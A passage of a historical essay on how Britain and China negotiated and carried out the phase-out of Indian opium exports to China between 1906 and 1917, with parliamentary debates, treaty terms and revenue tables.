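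Theodore Taylor, a Lancashire Liberal, moved that the House reaffirm "its conviction that the Indo-Chinese opium trade is morally indefensible" and request the government to bring the trade to a speedy close. He said that the House had passed the first part of the motion by a large majority in 1895, and nobody corrected him, but the House had voted the campaigners down that year. He was probably thinking of the unfinished vote of 1891.

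Taylor also proposed ways to replace the lost opium revenue. He argued that India could spend less on its army, which officials had long justified by the danger of a Russian invasion, now that Russia was "crippled". If that failed, he said, Britain should pay India a contribution for two or three years, because the crime had been a national one. He added that Chinese people who smoked less opium would buy more British manufactures.

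Morley replied that India should make its savings first and give up opium afterwards. He implied that the Chancellor of the Exchequer would quickly refuse any request for £3 million. He also warned that Britain had treaties with the princes who grew Malwa opium and could not simply order them to stop.

Morley agreed with the campaigners about the drug itself. He saw little use in doctors comparing opium with claret or champagne when whole nations had seen it at close quarters. He cited Japan, which kept opium out, and an American commission on opium in the Philippines, which the United States had recently taken from Spain and where Congress had banned the drug from 1908. But the commission had also found no evidence that China was anxious to be rid of opium, and because of that doubt Morley made his offer conditional. Britain would agree to a plan, even at some sacrifice, if China seriously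 and in good faith wanted to restrict consumption.

The House passed the motion without a vote. Morley told Lord Minto, the Viceroy, that a vote would have given it a majority of 200. Minto thanked him for explaining India's difficulties to the House and did not defend the trade. Ministers in the 1870s and 1880s had told the campaigners that India could not do without the money. Morley had instead named a condition that would oblige Britain to act, and meeting it depended on the Chinese government.

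### China's edict and its six proposals

The Qing court had its own reasons to act against opium. The Boxer Rebellion of 1900, a rising against foreigners, ended with eight foreign powers invading China and imposing an indemnity of £65 million. The court then began wide-ranging reforms to hold the country together, and officials who wanted to suppress opium gained influence. British officials in India had also encouraged them off the record. According to Gibbon, Baker had apparently told Tang Shaoyi, a senior Chinese negotiator, that India was willing to give up its exports.

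In May Morley told the Commons that a Chinese request to restrict the opium trade would not take long to discuss. In August he wrote to Minto about a long talk with Sir Ernest Satow, until recently the British minister in Peking, who said that important people in China were strongly opposed to opium. Given this, Morley wrote, no British government could resist such a request, even if it had to make up India's lost revenue from its own Exchequer.

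In September 1906 an imperial edict ordered the gradual suppression of poppy growing and opium use throughout China, within ten years. Morley told the House on 29 October, as Hansard (1906) records, that China had not yet sent Britain any proposals but that he would consider them sympathetically. A month later four ministers from the Chinese foreign office called on Sir John Jordan, Satow's successor, with a memorandum. The telegram that Jordan (1906), in *Sir J. Jordan to Sir Edward Grey*, sent to London summarised its six requests:

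1. Imports of Indian opium should fall by a tenth each year after 1907, from the average of 1901–05, while China cut its own production at the same rate.
2. A Chinese official should watch the Calcutta auctions and check how much opium left for export.
3. The tax on foreign opium in China should double, from 110 taels a picul to 220.
4. Hong Kong should stop preparing smoking opium for export to China.
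5. The foreign settlements in Chinese ports should control opium shops and dens as strictly as the Chinese authorities did outside them.
6. Britain should let China enforce its ban on imported morphia at once.

Defenders of the trade had argued since the 1870s that Chinese growers would make up for any cut in Indian supply, and the first request answered this objection. Britain had agreed to the morphia ban in a treaty of 1902, but France and Germany had still not agreed in December 1906. Officials in Calcutta regarded opium shipped from Hong Kong as that colony's business. They concentrated on the third request, which they thought revealed the purpose of the others.

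### The dispute over the Chinese duty

The existing tax dated from 1885, when Britain and China added an article to the Chefoo Convention. Indian opium went into a bonded warehouse when it reached a Chinese port. Before it left, the importer paid 110 taels a picul, of which 30 was customs duty and 80 was a transit tax called likin. China had insisted on the 80 taels in those talks. After paying, the importer was supposed to owe nothing more anywhere in the country.

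The Chinese and Indian governments both gained from this arrangement. China's central treasury collected the money at the port, before provincial officials or smugglers could divert it. In 1896 taxes on foreign opium supplied nearly a fifth of all Chinese customs revenue, according to figures that Newman cites. The arrangement also protected Indian opium from provincial taxes that might have priced it out of the market. When the authorities at Canton put a levy on prepared opium in 1904, British diplomats protested and threatened to end the arrangement.

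William Meyer, the financial secretary in Calcutta, wrote that for the trade to survive a doubling of the Chinese duty, the auction price of Bengal opium and the pass duty on Malwa opium would have to fall by as much as the Chinese duty rose. He called the doubling an "ingenious Chinese idea" for moving the revenue "from our coffers to theirs."

In the 1840s the British agent in Malwa had argued the opposite about the pass duty, that Chinese smokers paid for every increase. He and Meyer may both have been right. China grew little opium in the 1840s, but by 1906 it grew far more than it imported, and that competition made it hard for Indian sellers to pass on a tax. Estimates of China's revenue from Indian opium ranged from £600,000 to £850,000 a year. If Meyer was right, doubling the duty would have taken a further 20 to 28 per cent of the £3 million that India was earning.

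China's foreign ministers told Jordan that they intended "purely to impose a prohibitive duty, not to obtain increased revenue." Meyer replied that such a duty was inconsistent with their own plan for a gradual end. Cotton had said that the whole scheme depended on the duty. Baker, angrier than Meyer, called this "sheer nonsense", because the cuts would reduce imports and the duty would only raise revenue.

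A simple calculation supports the suspicion that China would profit. If imports fell by a tenth of their original level each year for ten years, and merchants still brought in all that the plan allowed, a duty of 220 taels would keep China's receipts above their old level for the first four years. Over the decade, receipts would total nine times the old yearly amount, compared with ten times if the trade had never shrunk and the duty had stayed at 110 taels. With the same reductions and a duty of 110 taels, they would total four and a half times. But the request for a higher duty does not prove bad faith, because China's government was about to destroy its own opium revenue and needed other income.

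Britain's legal position was also weaker than Meyer made it sound. Satow had told the Chinese that they could not raise the tax on Indian opium until the tax on native opium reached 110 taels, and China had since raised the native tax to 115. The Chinese also said that Indian opium was twice as strong, which would have justified a duty of 230 taels. They were wrong about the strength, because Chinese opium had improved. Consuls also reported that many districts had hardly raised the tax they actually collected. But Henry Howard, an under-secretary in Calcutta, admitted that the treaty might allow a duty in proportion to strength.

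The India Office was ready to concede a higher duty. Sir Arthur Godley, its senior official, wrote in February 1907 that if China could prove that Indian opium was taxed less, China's claim to a higher rate was "irresistible". Morley had the Viceroy warned by telegram that the next budget must allow for a rise. The duty did not change during the negotiations, which Gibbon attributes more to errors in the Chinese case than to British skill.

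### What officials in Calcutta wrote in private

Meyer, Baker and Howard set out their views in secret notes between December 1906 and February 1907, which Gibbon found in the Indian archives. A colleague whom the file calls Bepin Babu wrote them a history of China's opium policy since 1900. In 1901 China had proposed a state opium monopoly to help pay the Boxer indemnity, and the Government of India had objected that this would make India contribute to the indemnity indirectly. In 1904 Chinese officials had discussed a British loan of £1 million that depended on a similar monopoly. Bepin Babu concluded that all the reforms up to 1906 had been purely financial, though he granted that China was deeply in debt and had every right to tax opium.

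*Mr. Carnegie to Sir Edward Grey* (Carnegie, 1906), a despatch sent from the British legation in August 1906, supports him. It enclosed Chinese documents about a scheme to collect all the taxes on native opium together in eight provinces. The emperor had approved a new version of the scheme on 7 May, so the court was still improving its opium taxes only months before it ordered the end of opium that autumn.

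Howard thought the proposals were "not bona fide" and were intended mainly to raise the central government's revenue and perhaps build a monopoly under its control. He dismissed consuls' reports that people were smoking less in some places.

But China had more to lose than India. By Howard's own figures, it earned £5.4 million a year from native opium and another £600,000 to £700,000 from Indian imports, so it was offering to give up about twice what India earned. If China had only wanted more money, it could have kept raising the tax on native opium without promising to eradicate the crop. The officials had good evidence of what China wanted before September 1906 but very little for the period after.

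Their doubts about whether China could succeed were better founded. Meyer wrote that the government was trying to end in ten years a habit that had developed over at least a century and that eight million adults now had. By his figures, the central treasury received only £1.75 million of the £6.75 million that opium brought in. The provinces kept the rest and were unlikely to help destroy that revenue. Jordan reported that in Yunnan, one of the main poppy provinces, nobody could even compile the required record of how much land was under poppy.

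Experience in Burma made British officials even more pessimistic. The government there had tried since 1893 to limit opium to registered users, and Baker admitted that it had made "scarcely any appreciable progress", even though no poppy grew in Burma. Sir Harvey Adamson, a member of the Viceroy's council who had been a judge in Rangoon, wrote that the scarcity of opium had led people to smuggle morphia and cocaine, which he considered much worse.

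Baker advised his colleagues to leave their suspicions about China's good faith out of the letter to London and to stress the difficulty of the task instead. Historians who relied only on official despatches would therefore underestimate how much officials in Calcutta distrusted China.

Even so, the officials did not refuse. Meyer accepted that India could not object to an agreement to end the exports, as long as it was gradual and did not single out Indian opium for extra tax. He was willing to let a Chinese official watch the Calcutta sales, provided that the official did no more than report to his own government. J. F. Finlay, another finance official, thought it very important to have proof that China was really cutting its own crop. Otherwise, he wrote, Chinese opium would replace Indian opium and China would take over the revenue. He thought this was the most likely outcome anyway,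 and wanted to delay it for as long as possible.

Matching cuts protected India because they gave it grounds to stop its own if China did not keep its side. In its despatch of 21 February 1907, the Government of India told London that it did not want to refuse co-operation, but asked for caution because the loss would affect a great many growers and the princely states.

The Government of India had little say in the negotiations, which the Foreign Office conducted through Jordan. When the India Office drafted a letter suggesting that an officer from India might join the talks in Peking, Morley struck the sentence out as premature. London also pressed Calcutta to reduce its opium sales before there was any agreement with China, and in February 1907 the Government of India agreed to cut its monthly sales of Bengal opium from 4,400 chests to 4,000, starting in July. That month Morley complained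 to Minto about the "cynical incredulity" of people who doubted the Chinese. Some of the reformers might be knaves who were thinking only of revenue, he wrote, but reforms always began that way.

Morley did not give the campaigners everything they wanted either. Hansard (1907) reports that he told the Commons on 29 July that Britain accepted in principle a yearly cut of one-tenth until 1910, if China reduced its own crop equally. In August he told a group of campaigners that he preferred a gradual end to the trade, which he compared to leaving the top of a house by the stairs rather than the window.

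### Rival explanations

Many historians have argued that British opium policy was always mainly about money. Carl Trocki writes in *Opium, Empire and the Global Political Economy* that without opium there would have been no empire. M. Emdad-ul Haq argues that the Government of India tried to make up for the lost exports by selling more opium to Indians, which would mean that Britain still wanted the revenue.

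Gibbon objects that there was no single British motive. He thinks that by 1906 moral criticism at home and commercial and strategic aims in China outweighed the wish to protect the export revenue, and he credits Morley with the largest role. His account is convincing about London but less so about Calcutta, where officials raised the question of who would collect the money in nearly every note on the Chinese proposals. Gibbon is right that experience in Burma also shaped those notes, but the officials used Burma mainly to argue that India would lose its revenue for nothing.

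According to Gibbon, Newman also found that political and moral arguments had become more important than revenue by 1906. Newman emphasises how well the terms suited the Government of India, which could reduce its contracts with growers in an orderly way. The two historians differ over whether that government believed the Chinese reforms were sincere. Newman wrote that it did, but the secret notes show that several of its senior finance officials did not. T. D. Reins studies the same events as part of Chinese reform and nationalism, with British and American influence behind them. Newman rejects Reins's view that Britain had the stronger position in the talks of 1910 and 1911.

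The Liberal government of 1892, like that of 1906, faced a House of Commons with many opponents of the trade and had several in office, but Gladstone sent the question to a Royal Commission. By 1906 opium earned much less, the Secretary of State for India sympathised with the campaigners, and China soon made an offer. Because these changes came close together, Britain's agreement does not show which of them mattered most.

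The order of events suggests that no single cause was enough to make Britain agree. Falling dependence on opium cannot have been enough, because opium had earned about £3 million a year since the mid-1890s without anyone in government proposing to give it up. Nor was moral pressure, because Morley accepted the resolution in May and then waited for China. A Chinese offer had not been enough around 1870, when British ministers ignored the proposals for joint action that reached them. In 1892, the secretary of the anti-opium society suggested a joint reduction to the Chinese statesman Li Hongzhang, but Li refused.

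The claim that trade and diplomacy led Britain to end the exports needs better evidence. Gibbon argues that the Foreign Office wanted to keep China intact and win its goodwill ahead of rivals such as the United States. This may be true, but Grey handed the subject to Morley in March 1906 with evident relief, which would be odd if he thought British influence in China depended on it. Foreign Office minutes from before the resolution could settle the point if they show officials or exporters asking for an end to the opium trade in order to sell more of other goods.

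Comparing India with other British authorities in Asia could test the fiscal explanation. Gibbon notes that Hong Kong and the council that ran Shanghai's foreign settlement were often less willing than India to help China, though they faced the same campaigners and the same Chinese government. If opium supplied a larger share of their budgets than of India's, that would suggest that dependence on opium revenue still determined how hard officials resisted. Haq's argument depends instead on the figures for opium sold inside India after 1907.

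Morley's letter of August 1906 is the best evidence that he would have acted even at a higher cost, because in it he was willing to imagine Britain paying. But the letter was private, and he wrote it when the sum at stake was £3 million a year and falling. In 1893 Gladstone had expected a cost of £6 million a year, including compensation, and no record from 1906 shows whether Morley's Cabinet would have accepted that amount.

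## How the phase-out worked, 1908–1917

Britain and China settled the terms of the phase-out in 1907, and the cuts began on 1 January 1908. Their Ten Year Agreement was based on the trade of 1901–05, when India exported an average of 67,000 chests a year, 51,000 of them to China. India was to export 5,100 fewer chests each year, a tenth of the Chinese share, so that its exports to China would end in 1917. China was to cut its own poppy crop at the same rate.

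At first Britain committed itself for only three years. Ernest Bennett, an Oxfordshire member, told the Commons in May 1908 that the Government of India had objected to China's original plan because it "would commit India to the complete suppression of an important trade" (Hansard 1908). A three-year trial let India make the early cuts without promising the rest. The cuts would continue after 1910 if China had reduced its production and consumption by then.

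The Chinese court publicly accepted the test in an imperial decree of March 1908, which Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, read to the House. The court said that wasting the three years would be a poor return for British help, and that China would bear the responsibility if it failed.

### Counting chests in India

China had asked Britain to limit imports of Indian opium. The agreement instead limited India's exports to all countries, which was much easier to carry out. The Government of India could make these cuts alone, because it already decided how many Bengal chests went to auction and no Malwa chest could lawfully leave without its pass. A limit on imports would have required Chinese customs officers to turn away cargoes that merchants had a treaty right to land.

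But merchants still chose where to ship the opium they bought. If the price rose in China, they could send opium there that would otherwise have gone to Singapore or Java, and China's imports would then fall by less than India's exports.

The choice also affected who would profit from the shortage. When a government restricts the supply of something people still want, the price rises, and the extra money tends to go to whoever controls the right to sell. Bidders at Calcutta now competed for fewer chests, so the Indian treasury stood to gain. If China had sold a limited number of import licences, much of that money would have gone to Beijing.

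The first cut reduced exports only slightly because it was measured from an average that was higher than recent exports. The Chinese had suggested the base period for that average. According to Hansard (1909), India exported 63,053 chests in 1905, 65,617 in 1906 and 63,415 in 1907. In 1908 it exported 62,408, about 1,000 fewer than the year before and about 500 more than the 61,900 that the plan implied. The serious reduction began with a limit of 56,800 chests for 1909.

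Most of the reduction fell on Bengal opium, which the government could cut without negotiating with any prince. A confidential British Government paper put Bengal sales for 1908 at 3,900 chests a month, compared with the 4,400 originally fixed for 1907, a difference of 6,000 chests over a full year. Officials also limited the Bengal poppy crop of 1907–08 to 562,000 acres, down from an average of 615,000 in the five years before 1906–07.

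### Checking China's side

In the 1908 debate, the Earl of Ronaldshay, a Conservative who had recently travelled through Sichuan, argued against members who wanted to stop the exports at once. When he had asked people there about the end of Indian imports, he usually found the peasants "simply jubilant", because they expected to sell more of their own opium. An acre of poppy earned a farmer about £5 17s, compared with about £4 6s for wheat. Ronaldshay also quoted an official report that a Chinese opium tax office had urged farmers to plant poppy to raise revenue, despite the 1906 edict.

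Grey agreed that the two countries should make their cuts together. He did not want the opium question to become part of a Chinese version of "tariff reform", the British campaign for import duties to protect home producers.

China could check India's cuts fairly easily, because the number of chests was on public record and Britain let a Chinese official watch the Calcutta auctions, though without any power to interfere. China's own cuts were harder to check, since nobody could count the poppies across the whole country. The British relied on their consuls and on missionaries, who reported what they saw in their own districts.

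Early reports from the towns were much better than those from the countryside. William Johnson, who moved the 1908 resolution, described how officials in Fuzhou closed 3,000 opium shops without compensation. When a thousand traders met to protest, the authorities locked up the man who brought their petition. Officials could close city shops more easily than they could find poppy fields in western valleys, and Grey admitted that the edict had not yet had the effect it should have had on poppy growing.

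By October 1909 the evidence had improved. Jordan sent London a report by Max Müller, his legation's councillor. In *Despatches from His Majesty's Minister at Peking*, Jordan concluded that there had been "a very sensible diminution" in both opium smoking and poppy growing. Sir Alexander Hosie, a British consular official who knew western China well, then made a long tour of the poppy provinces. In March 1911 he reported that officials had suppressed the crop in Shanxi and, at least for the time being, in Sichuan, and had reduced it by three-quarters in Yunnan. He found very little change in Shaanxi.

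China could not supply reliable statistics for the whole country, so the Government of India accepted general evidence of a large reduction instead. This was sensible, since strict proof was impossible and India's opium revenue had already risen.

### The agreement of May 1911

Jordan and a Chinese minister signed a new agreement in Beijing on 8 May 1911. In it, Britain recognised China's sincerity and its "pronounced success" during the trial (*Agreement between the United Kingdom and China relating to Opium*, UK Treaty Series, 1911). Britain agreed to continue the cuts for the remaining seven years, and to stop exports sooner if China gave clear proof that it no longer grew opium.

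A Chinese province could shut out Indian opium before the rest of the country had ended poppy growing, if it could show that it had ended its own and kept out opium from other provinces. This rule rewarded provincial governments for finishing the work and let the British press each province separately. Canton and Shanghai, the main ports of entry, were to stay open to Indian opium until the last stage.

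British officials could travel and investigate at any time, accompanied by a Chinese official if China wished. Both governments had to accept the British officials' decision on how much poppy was growing, so Britain, whose Indian opium competed with the Chinese crop, had the final say on whether Chinese growers had stopped. China probably accepted this because otherwise the two governments would have kept arguing over evidence while opium continued to arrive.

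The new terms also restricted merchants' freedom to choose where their opium went. The Government of India would issue a numbered export permit for each chest bound for China, and an official would seal the chest. A Chinese official would receive a copy of the permit before the opium left. After a short transition, Indian opium not certified in this way would have no right to enter any treaty port, provided the other treaty powers agreed. The Government of India also cut its exports to other countries, to 14,000 chests in 1911 and 13,200 in 1912, to leave less for smugglers to divert to China.

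India could issue 30,600 permits in 1911 (51,000 less four yearly cuts of 5,100) and 5,100 fewer each year after that. Merchants already held a lot of uncertified opium in the Chinese ports and Hong Kong, and the two governments agreed to subtract it from India's permits in three equal parts, from 1912 to 1914. The limits that ministers later announced suggest a total deduction of about 11,500 chests.

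The import duty on Indian opium rose from 110 taels per hundred catties (about 133 pounds) to 350 once China taxed its own opium at an equivalent rate, which Prince Qing set at 230 taels for the Chinese government. The rates differed because Indian opium was treated as stronger. The Chinese had insisted in 1906 that it was twice as strong, and the two sides had settled on a ratio of about one and a half.

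Five years earlier, China had asked for only 220 taels, and Meyer, in Calcutta, had expected India to bear the whole increase. At the new rate, 30,600 chests of a hundred catties would bring China 10.7 million taels a year, nearly twice what 51,000 chests had brought at the old rate. India could now tolerate the higher duty because smokers were paying far more for its opium.

In return, China promised to remove the restrictions and extra taxes that provincial authorities had placed on the wholesale trade, but it kept the right to suppress smoking and regulate retail sales. These terms conflicted, because wholesalers had no business if their customers could not sell to smokers. Within eighteen months, this conflict had brought the trade to a standstill.

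### Why the revenue rose

Sir Henry Cotton, the retired Indian official who wanted the trade to end, had predicted in 1908 that smaller exports would raise prices at Calcutta and make up for part of the loss. They more than made up for it. Edwin Montagu, the junior minister for India, gave the Commons the net revenue in February 1911 (Hansard (1911)):

| Year | Net opium revenue | Compared with 1906–07 |
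|---|---|---|
| 1906–07 | £3,747,236 | – |
| 1907–08 | £3,575,545 | 5% lower |
| 1908–09 | £4,648,700 | 24% higher |
| 1909–10 | £4,418,200 | 18% higher |

India received £12.6 million in those last three years, £1.4 million more than it would have earned at the 1906–07 rate. Montagu attributed this to higher prices and lower spending, which he said normally follow when a seller restricts supply.

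If the government sells N chests at a margin of m each, it earns Nm. After cutting sales by a fraction x, it has to raise the price enough to earn a margin of m/(1 − x) on each of the remaining (1 − x)N chests to keep the same income. The margin therefore has to rise by a fraction x/(1 − x). The table applies this formula to the basic schedule, before the extra deductions for uncertified opium.

| Year | Chests for China | Cut from 51,000 | Rise in margin that keeps income level |
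|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 45,900 | 10% | 11% |
| 1909 | 40,800 | 20% | 25% |
| 1910 | 35,700 | 30% | 43% |
| 1911 | 30,600 | 40% | 67% |
| 1912 | 25,500 | 50% | 100% |
| 1913 | 20,400 | 60% | 150% |
| 1914 | 15,300 | 70% | 233% |
| 1915 | 10,200 | 80% | 400% |
| 1916 | 5,100 | 90% | 900% |
| 1917 | 0 | 100% | none would be enough |

With steady costs, the auction price did not have to rise by as large a percentage as the margin. If costs were a third of the original price, as in 1857, a price rise of 29 per cent would have increased the margin by 43 per cent and offset the revenue lost in the first three years of cuts.

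India therefore absorbed the early cuts easily, and its income grew even as it made almost a third of the reduction. The late cuts were very hard to absorb because the whole loss came at the end.

India's own cuts cannot explain most of the rise in price. In 1907 Jordan estimated that China grew six-sevenths of the opium it consumed and bought the rest from India. Edmund Harvey, an MP for Leeds who supported the campaigners, told the Commons in 1913 that Chinese production had since fallen by about three-quarters and imports from India by half. On those figures, the total supply had shrunk by 71 per cent, and nine-tenths of that reduction came from China's campaign against its own growers. India's share of the supply had risen from 14 to 25 per cent. China had also shut out Persian and Turkish opium for more than a year, and merchants had been stockpiling since 1909 in case of a complete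 ban.

According to Towyn Jones, a Welsh Liberal speaking in the same debate, the price of opium had increased fourfold (Hansard (1913)). Leslie Scott, a member who was well informed about the merchants' accounts, said the Government of India now collected a pass duty of 1,200 rupees on a Malwa chest and auctioned the right to export it to China for an average of 2,300 rupees more. About two-thirds of the government's income from the chest therefore came from the shortage.

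That was a margin of 3,500 rupees a chest. Morley's figure of £3 million for opium revenue in 1906, spread over 67,000 chests, comes to about 670 rupees a chest. A margin five times as large would offset an 80 per cent cut in the number of chests, which the basic schedule did not reach until 1915.

The same high price worked against the Chinese government. Each field that its officials cleared made poppy more valuable to the farmers who still grew it. Jones said that farmers asked why their government should punish them for growing what foreigners were allowed to import. Enforcement was often brutal. A report from Sichuan that Harvey quoted with approval described officials executing growers and confiscating their land. China bore the burden of enforcing the shortage while India collected much of the profit.

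### What India gained and lost

Campaigners soon argued that India had already received all the money it could reasonably expect. Jones told the House that opium had produced more than £20 million in five and a quarter years, compared with an expected £11.25 million in three. The expected sum works out to £3.75 million a year, almost exactly the revenue of 1906–07. At that rate, opium would have produced £19.7 million in five and a quarter years, so by Jones's figures India had roughly kept its old income.

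If opium revenue had fallen by a tenth of its original level each year, India would have received about £13.5 million by 1913 and £16.9 million over the full ten years. Theodore Taylor, who had moved the 1906 resolution, was right that India had already collected more than that ten-year total by 1913.

Scott's figures suggest that India did better still. He said that in the last two years the government had estimated opium revenue at a little over £4 million and had received £1.5 million to £2.5 million more. If he meant each year, India received roughly £24 million to £26 million in the five years to March 1913, counting only the budget estimate for 1910–11. That is £5 million to £7 million more than it would have received in five years at the 1906–07 rate, though some of the gain may have come from opium sold in India or in other countries.

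After that the income from China stopped. Using Morley's figure of £3 million a year, India would have lost about £14 million between the spring of 1913 and the end of 1917, or £7 million to £9 million after subtracting the earlier gain. A steady fall of a tenth a year would have cost £16.5 million over the decade. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the rise in prices about halved the cost of the phase-out and gave India five years to prepare for the loss of income.

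Officials eased the phase-out by budgeting cautiously. For 1910–11 they expected only £3.55 million from opium, almost £900,000 less than in the previous year, and Montagu said that the result would probably be much higher. A government that bases its spending on the lower figure is less likely to miss the extra money later. In 1913 Harvey believed that the budget balanced without any income from the China trade. Gershom Stewart, another member, noted that the Finance Member was putting £460,000 of his surplus into education and hospitals. Sir John Rees, a former Indian official who opposed the campaigners, warned that two or three bad years could quickly erase this financial security.

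Britain did not offer to share the cost. While the two governments were negotiating the 1907 terms, Rees asked which British revenue would compensate India. Morley replied that it was too early to forecast the loss or how it would be dealt with (Hansard). Prices then rose, so ministers did not have to give a fuller answer.

The growers had no share in the higher price, since the government bought their crop at a fixed rate, and many now lost their contracts. Cotton did not think the loss would hurt them. He told the House in 1908 that growers protested year after year against having to plant poppy. They received between £1 million and £1.25 million for some 600,000 acres of the best village land, or about 25 to 31 rupees an acre, and he was sure that food crops or sugar cane would pay much better (Hansard). Montagu said in 1913 that there was considerable evidence for this, particularly in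 the United Provinces, which included the Benares opium country. Neither man mentioned the interest-free advances. Many families had used these to pay their rent and would now have to borrow elsewhere.

The Opium Department discharged officers as opium manufacture contracted. In March 1912 a member of the Viceroy's legislature asked how many of them now had suitable posts elsewhere in the government, and whether the government expected to find such posts for all those still fit to serve (proceedings of the Council of the Governor General of India, 1912).

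The Malwa traders had a stronger complaint. In 1908 the Government of India had closed several markets in British India to their opium, including Bombay, Madras and the Central Provinces, and in 1913 it stopped the China trade as well. In June of that year, Rees told the Commons that the government had offered to buy 11,060 chests by tender, about a quarter of the traders' stocks, which would have left some 33,000 chests without a buyer (Hansard (1913)). He asked why the traders could not export to the Straits Settlements, which took opium only from Bihar. Rees was arguing for the traders, but his question shows that the government was protecting its own opium in the few remaining markets. Farmers who grew Malwa opium lost their customers, and the princes whose land they farmed could no longer tax the crop.

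### Opium that nobody could sell

A revolution broke out in China in October 1911. Sichuan was among the first provinces to revolt, and the last emperor abdicated early the next year. The central government lost control of much of the country, and farmers in many districts planted poppy again. Officials of the new Republic resumed suppressing opium during 1912 but made little distinction between Chinese opium and the Indian opium that the treaty protected.

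Several provinces obstructed the trade so thoroughly that it stopped. British ministers considered this a breach of the 1911 agreement, especially in provinces where farmers were growing poppy openly. According to Jones, the Chinese government replied that it had left the wholesale trade alone and had only used its right to control retail sales. Both accounts could be true, because few wholesalers would buy opium that shops could not sell.

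Besides protesting, Britain sent a gunboat when Chinese authorities at Anqing, on the Yangtze, burned opium that belonged to a Chinese owner. Harvey asked the House to imagine a French gunboat going up the Thames to Oxford over a harsh local measure against absinthe.

Merchants had meanwhile kept buying opium at Calcutta and Bombay, at the highest prices in the trade's history, and shipping it to Shanghai and Hong Kong. By the end of 1912 they could not sell it. *Colonial Office to Foreign Office* (Read, 1912) relays a telegram of 13 December from the governor of Hong Kong, who reported that importers and British banks put the unsold stocks at £12 million and called the situation critical.

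Other estimates were much lower. Scott counted 27,500 chests in January 1913 and valued them at £8 million, based on what the owners had paid for opium, permits and freight. Harvey thought the stocks were worth less than £4 million. Scott's figure is the best guide to the possible loss because it leaves out the profit the merchants hoped to make. Jones said banks had lent between £4 million and £5 million against the opium.

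The same week, Jordan reported from Beijing that trade in Indian opium at Shanghai had stopped completely. On 16 December the Government of India telegraphed London that its worst fears had come true. In the telegram, which Holderness (1912) forwarded in *India Office to Foreign Office*, it urged that China "should be induced to observe the opium agreement", citing the interests of the Malwa states, Indian merchants and taxpayers. Lord Crewe, who had succeeded Morley as Secretary of State for India, agreed and asked the Foreign Office to put further strong pressure on China.

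In December 1912, after five years of cuts and more revenue than it had expected, the Government of India was still asking London to help it sell opium in China against the Chinese government's wishes. It was defending a treaty that China had signed freely, a better case than its predecessors had in the 1840s. But it also had money at stake, because few merchants would bid for new chests while old ones sat unsold in warehouses.

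Within three weeks the government had made the only change open to it. On 6 January 1913 Francis Acland, a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons that Britain did not intend to end the 1911 agreement, and that the Government of India was suspending sales of certified opium (Hansard (1913)). Parliament had debated the sales for seventy years, but they first stopped because the market was full and more auctions would only have added to the stocks and reduced their value.

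### The end of sales

On 7 May 1913 Jones asked the House to release China from its obligation to admit Indian opium and to let the country refuse the stocks in the ports. Rees moved an amendment opposing any change that did not protect Indian taxpayers and compensate the merchants at British expense.

They also argued about whether China was keeping its side of the bargain. Rees read extracts from missionaries' letters that *The Times* had printed in January. According to one letter, the head of the anti-opium bureau in one town smoked opium, and so did his wife and daughter. Taylor then read the next lines of the letter, which *The Times* had left out. According to those lines, a new magistrate had arrived, the head of the bureau had fled, and his wife and daughter were in prison. Taylor claimed that China now grew less than a tenth of the poppy it had grown ten years before. Taylor was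 a partisan, and poppy had certainly returned in some places, but the episode shows how easily selective quotation could mislead members about a country few of them had seen.

The merchants' case was harder to dismiss. Scott pointed out that the Government of India had already been paid for every chest in the ports, while the traders and their banks bore all the risk. The traders had bought the opium at official sales, relying on a treaty. He suggested that the government use its large profits to help take the stocks off the market. Rees quoted Acland's earlier remark that the merchants must have known their trade was highly speculative, and replied that it would be a bad day when trusting the British government counted as speculation.

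Harvey and Taylor proposed other ways to deal with the opium stocks. Harvey mentioned the idea that Britain could compensate the owners with part of the Boxer indemnity, which China was still paying. Although both men called the trade a crime against the Chinese, they also suggested selling the opium in places where smoking was still legal, such as Siam and the Dutch East Indies. Taylor would have preferred a public subscription to buy the stocks and burn them, and he offered to contribute.

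Montagu then announced that India was selling no opium for China and would not do so again, on the one condition that China remained determined to get rid of its own poppy. The treaty still allowed India 16,500 chests in 1913 and another 26,781 over the following three years. He said India might have earned about £11 million from those 26,781 chests.

That estimate looks high. It comes to about £411 a chest, while Scott's valuation of the stocks implies that merchants had been paying about £290, including freight. At that price the chests would have sold for £7.8 million, before deducting the cost of making the Bengal opium. Even this assumes that merchants would have kept buying, and the right India gave up, though valuable, was becoming harder to use every year. China had closed five provinces, including Sichuan, to Indian opium by the end of August 1911 and two more in January 1913. British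 and Chinese officials were about to inspect three others.

Montagu held China to its obligation to admit the opium stocks. He put them at about 20,000 chests and said they were moving inland at 2,000 a month, so they would be gone in roughly a year. He argued that admitting them would help the Chinese government, which could tell its farmers that foreign opium came only because they grew poppy themselves. If the stocks went elsewhere, he said, the farmers would have a reason to plant more poppy for unsatisfied smokers.

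This was the old argument for matching cuts, and it had some force. It also happened to rescue the merchants and banks at no cost to the British or Indian treasury. When Taylor asked whether Britain would give way if China objected to taking the stocks, Montagu would not say. Rees withdrew his amendment after hearing that the opium at Shanghai would reach its market, and Jones withdrew his motion, hoping that China might still not have to take the opium.

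Certified opium that merchants had already bought kept arriving for some months. Hong Kong's *Annual Report 1914* dates the last imports from India to January 1914. After that, the only trade was in the stocks left in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which China absorbed much more slowly than Montagu had predicted. According to the colony's *Annual Report 1916*, Hong Kong merchants still held about 970 chests of certified opium at the beginning of 1916, exported only 263 during the year, and had about 745 left on 31 December. In 1917 the Chinese government declared that the 1911 agreement had expired and closed the entire country to Indian opium.

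## What continued after exports to China ended

After it stopped selling opium to China, the Government of India continued to supply excise opium to consumers in British India and to export opium to other parts of Asia, mostly for colonial governments to resell to smokers. Dixon, who wrote to defend both businesses, gives the revenue before costs.

| Year | Exports | Excise opium | Share of India's gross revenue | Excise chests consumed |
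|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910–11 | £7.24m | £0.98m | 10.2% | – |
| 1911–12 | £4.90m | £1.01m | 7.1% | 8,334 |
| 1912–13 | £3.32m | £1.15m | 5.1% | 8,490 |
| 1913–14 | £1.28m | £1.36m | 3.1% | 8,610 |
| 1914–15 | £1.23m | £1.37m | 3.2% | 8,311 |
| 1915–16 | £1.50m | £1.42m | 3.5% | 8,066 |
| 1916–17 | £2.46m | £1.37m | 3.9% | 8,099 |
| 1917–18 | £2.14m | £1.46m | 3.2% | 8,262 |
| 1918–19 | £2.45m | £1.59m | 3.3% | 7,893 |
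| 1919–20 | £2.39m | £1.68m | – | 7,480 |
| 1920–21 | £1.95m | – | – | – |

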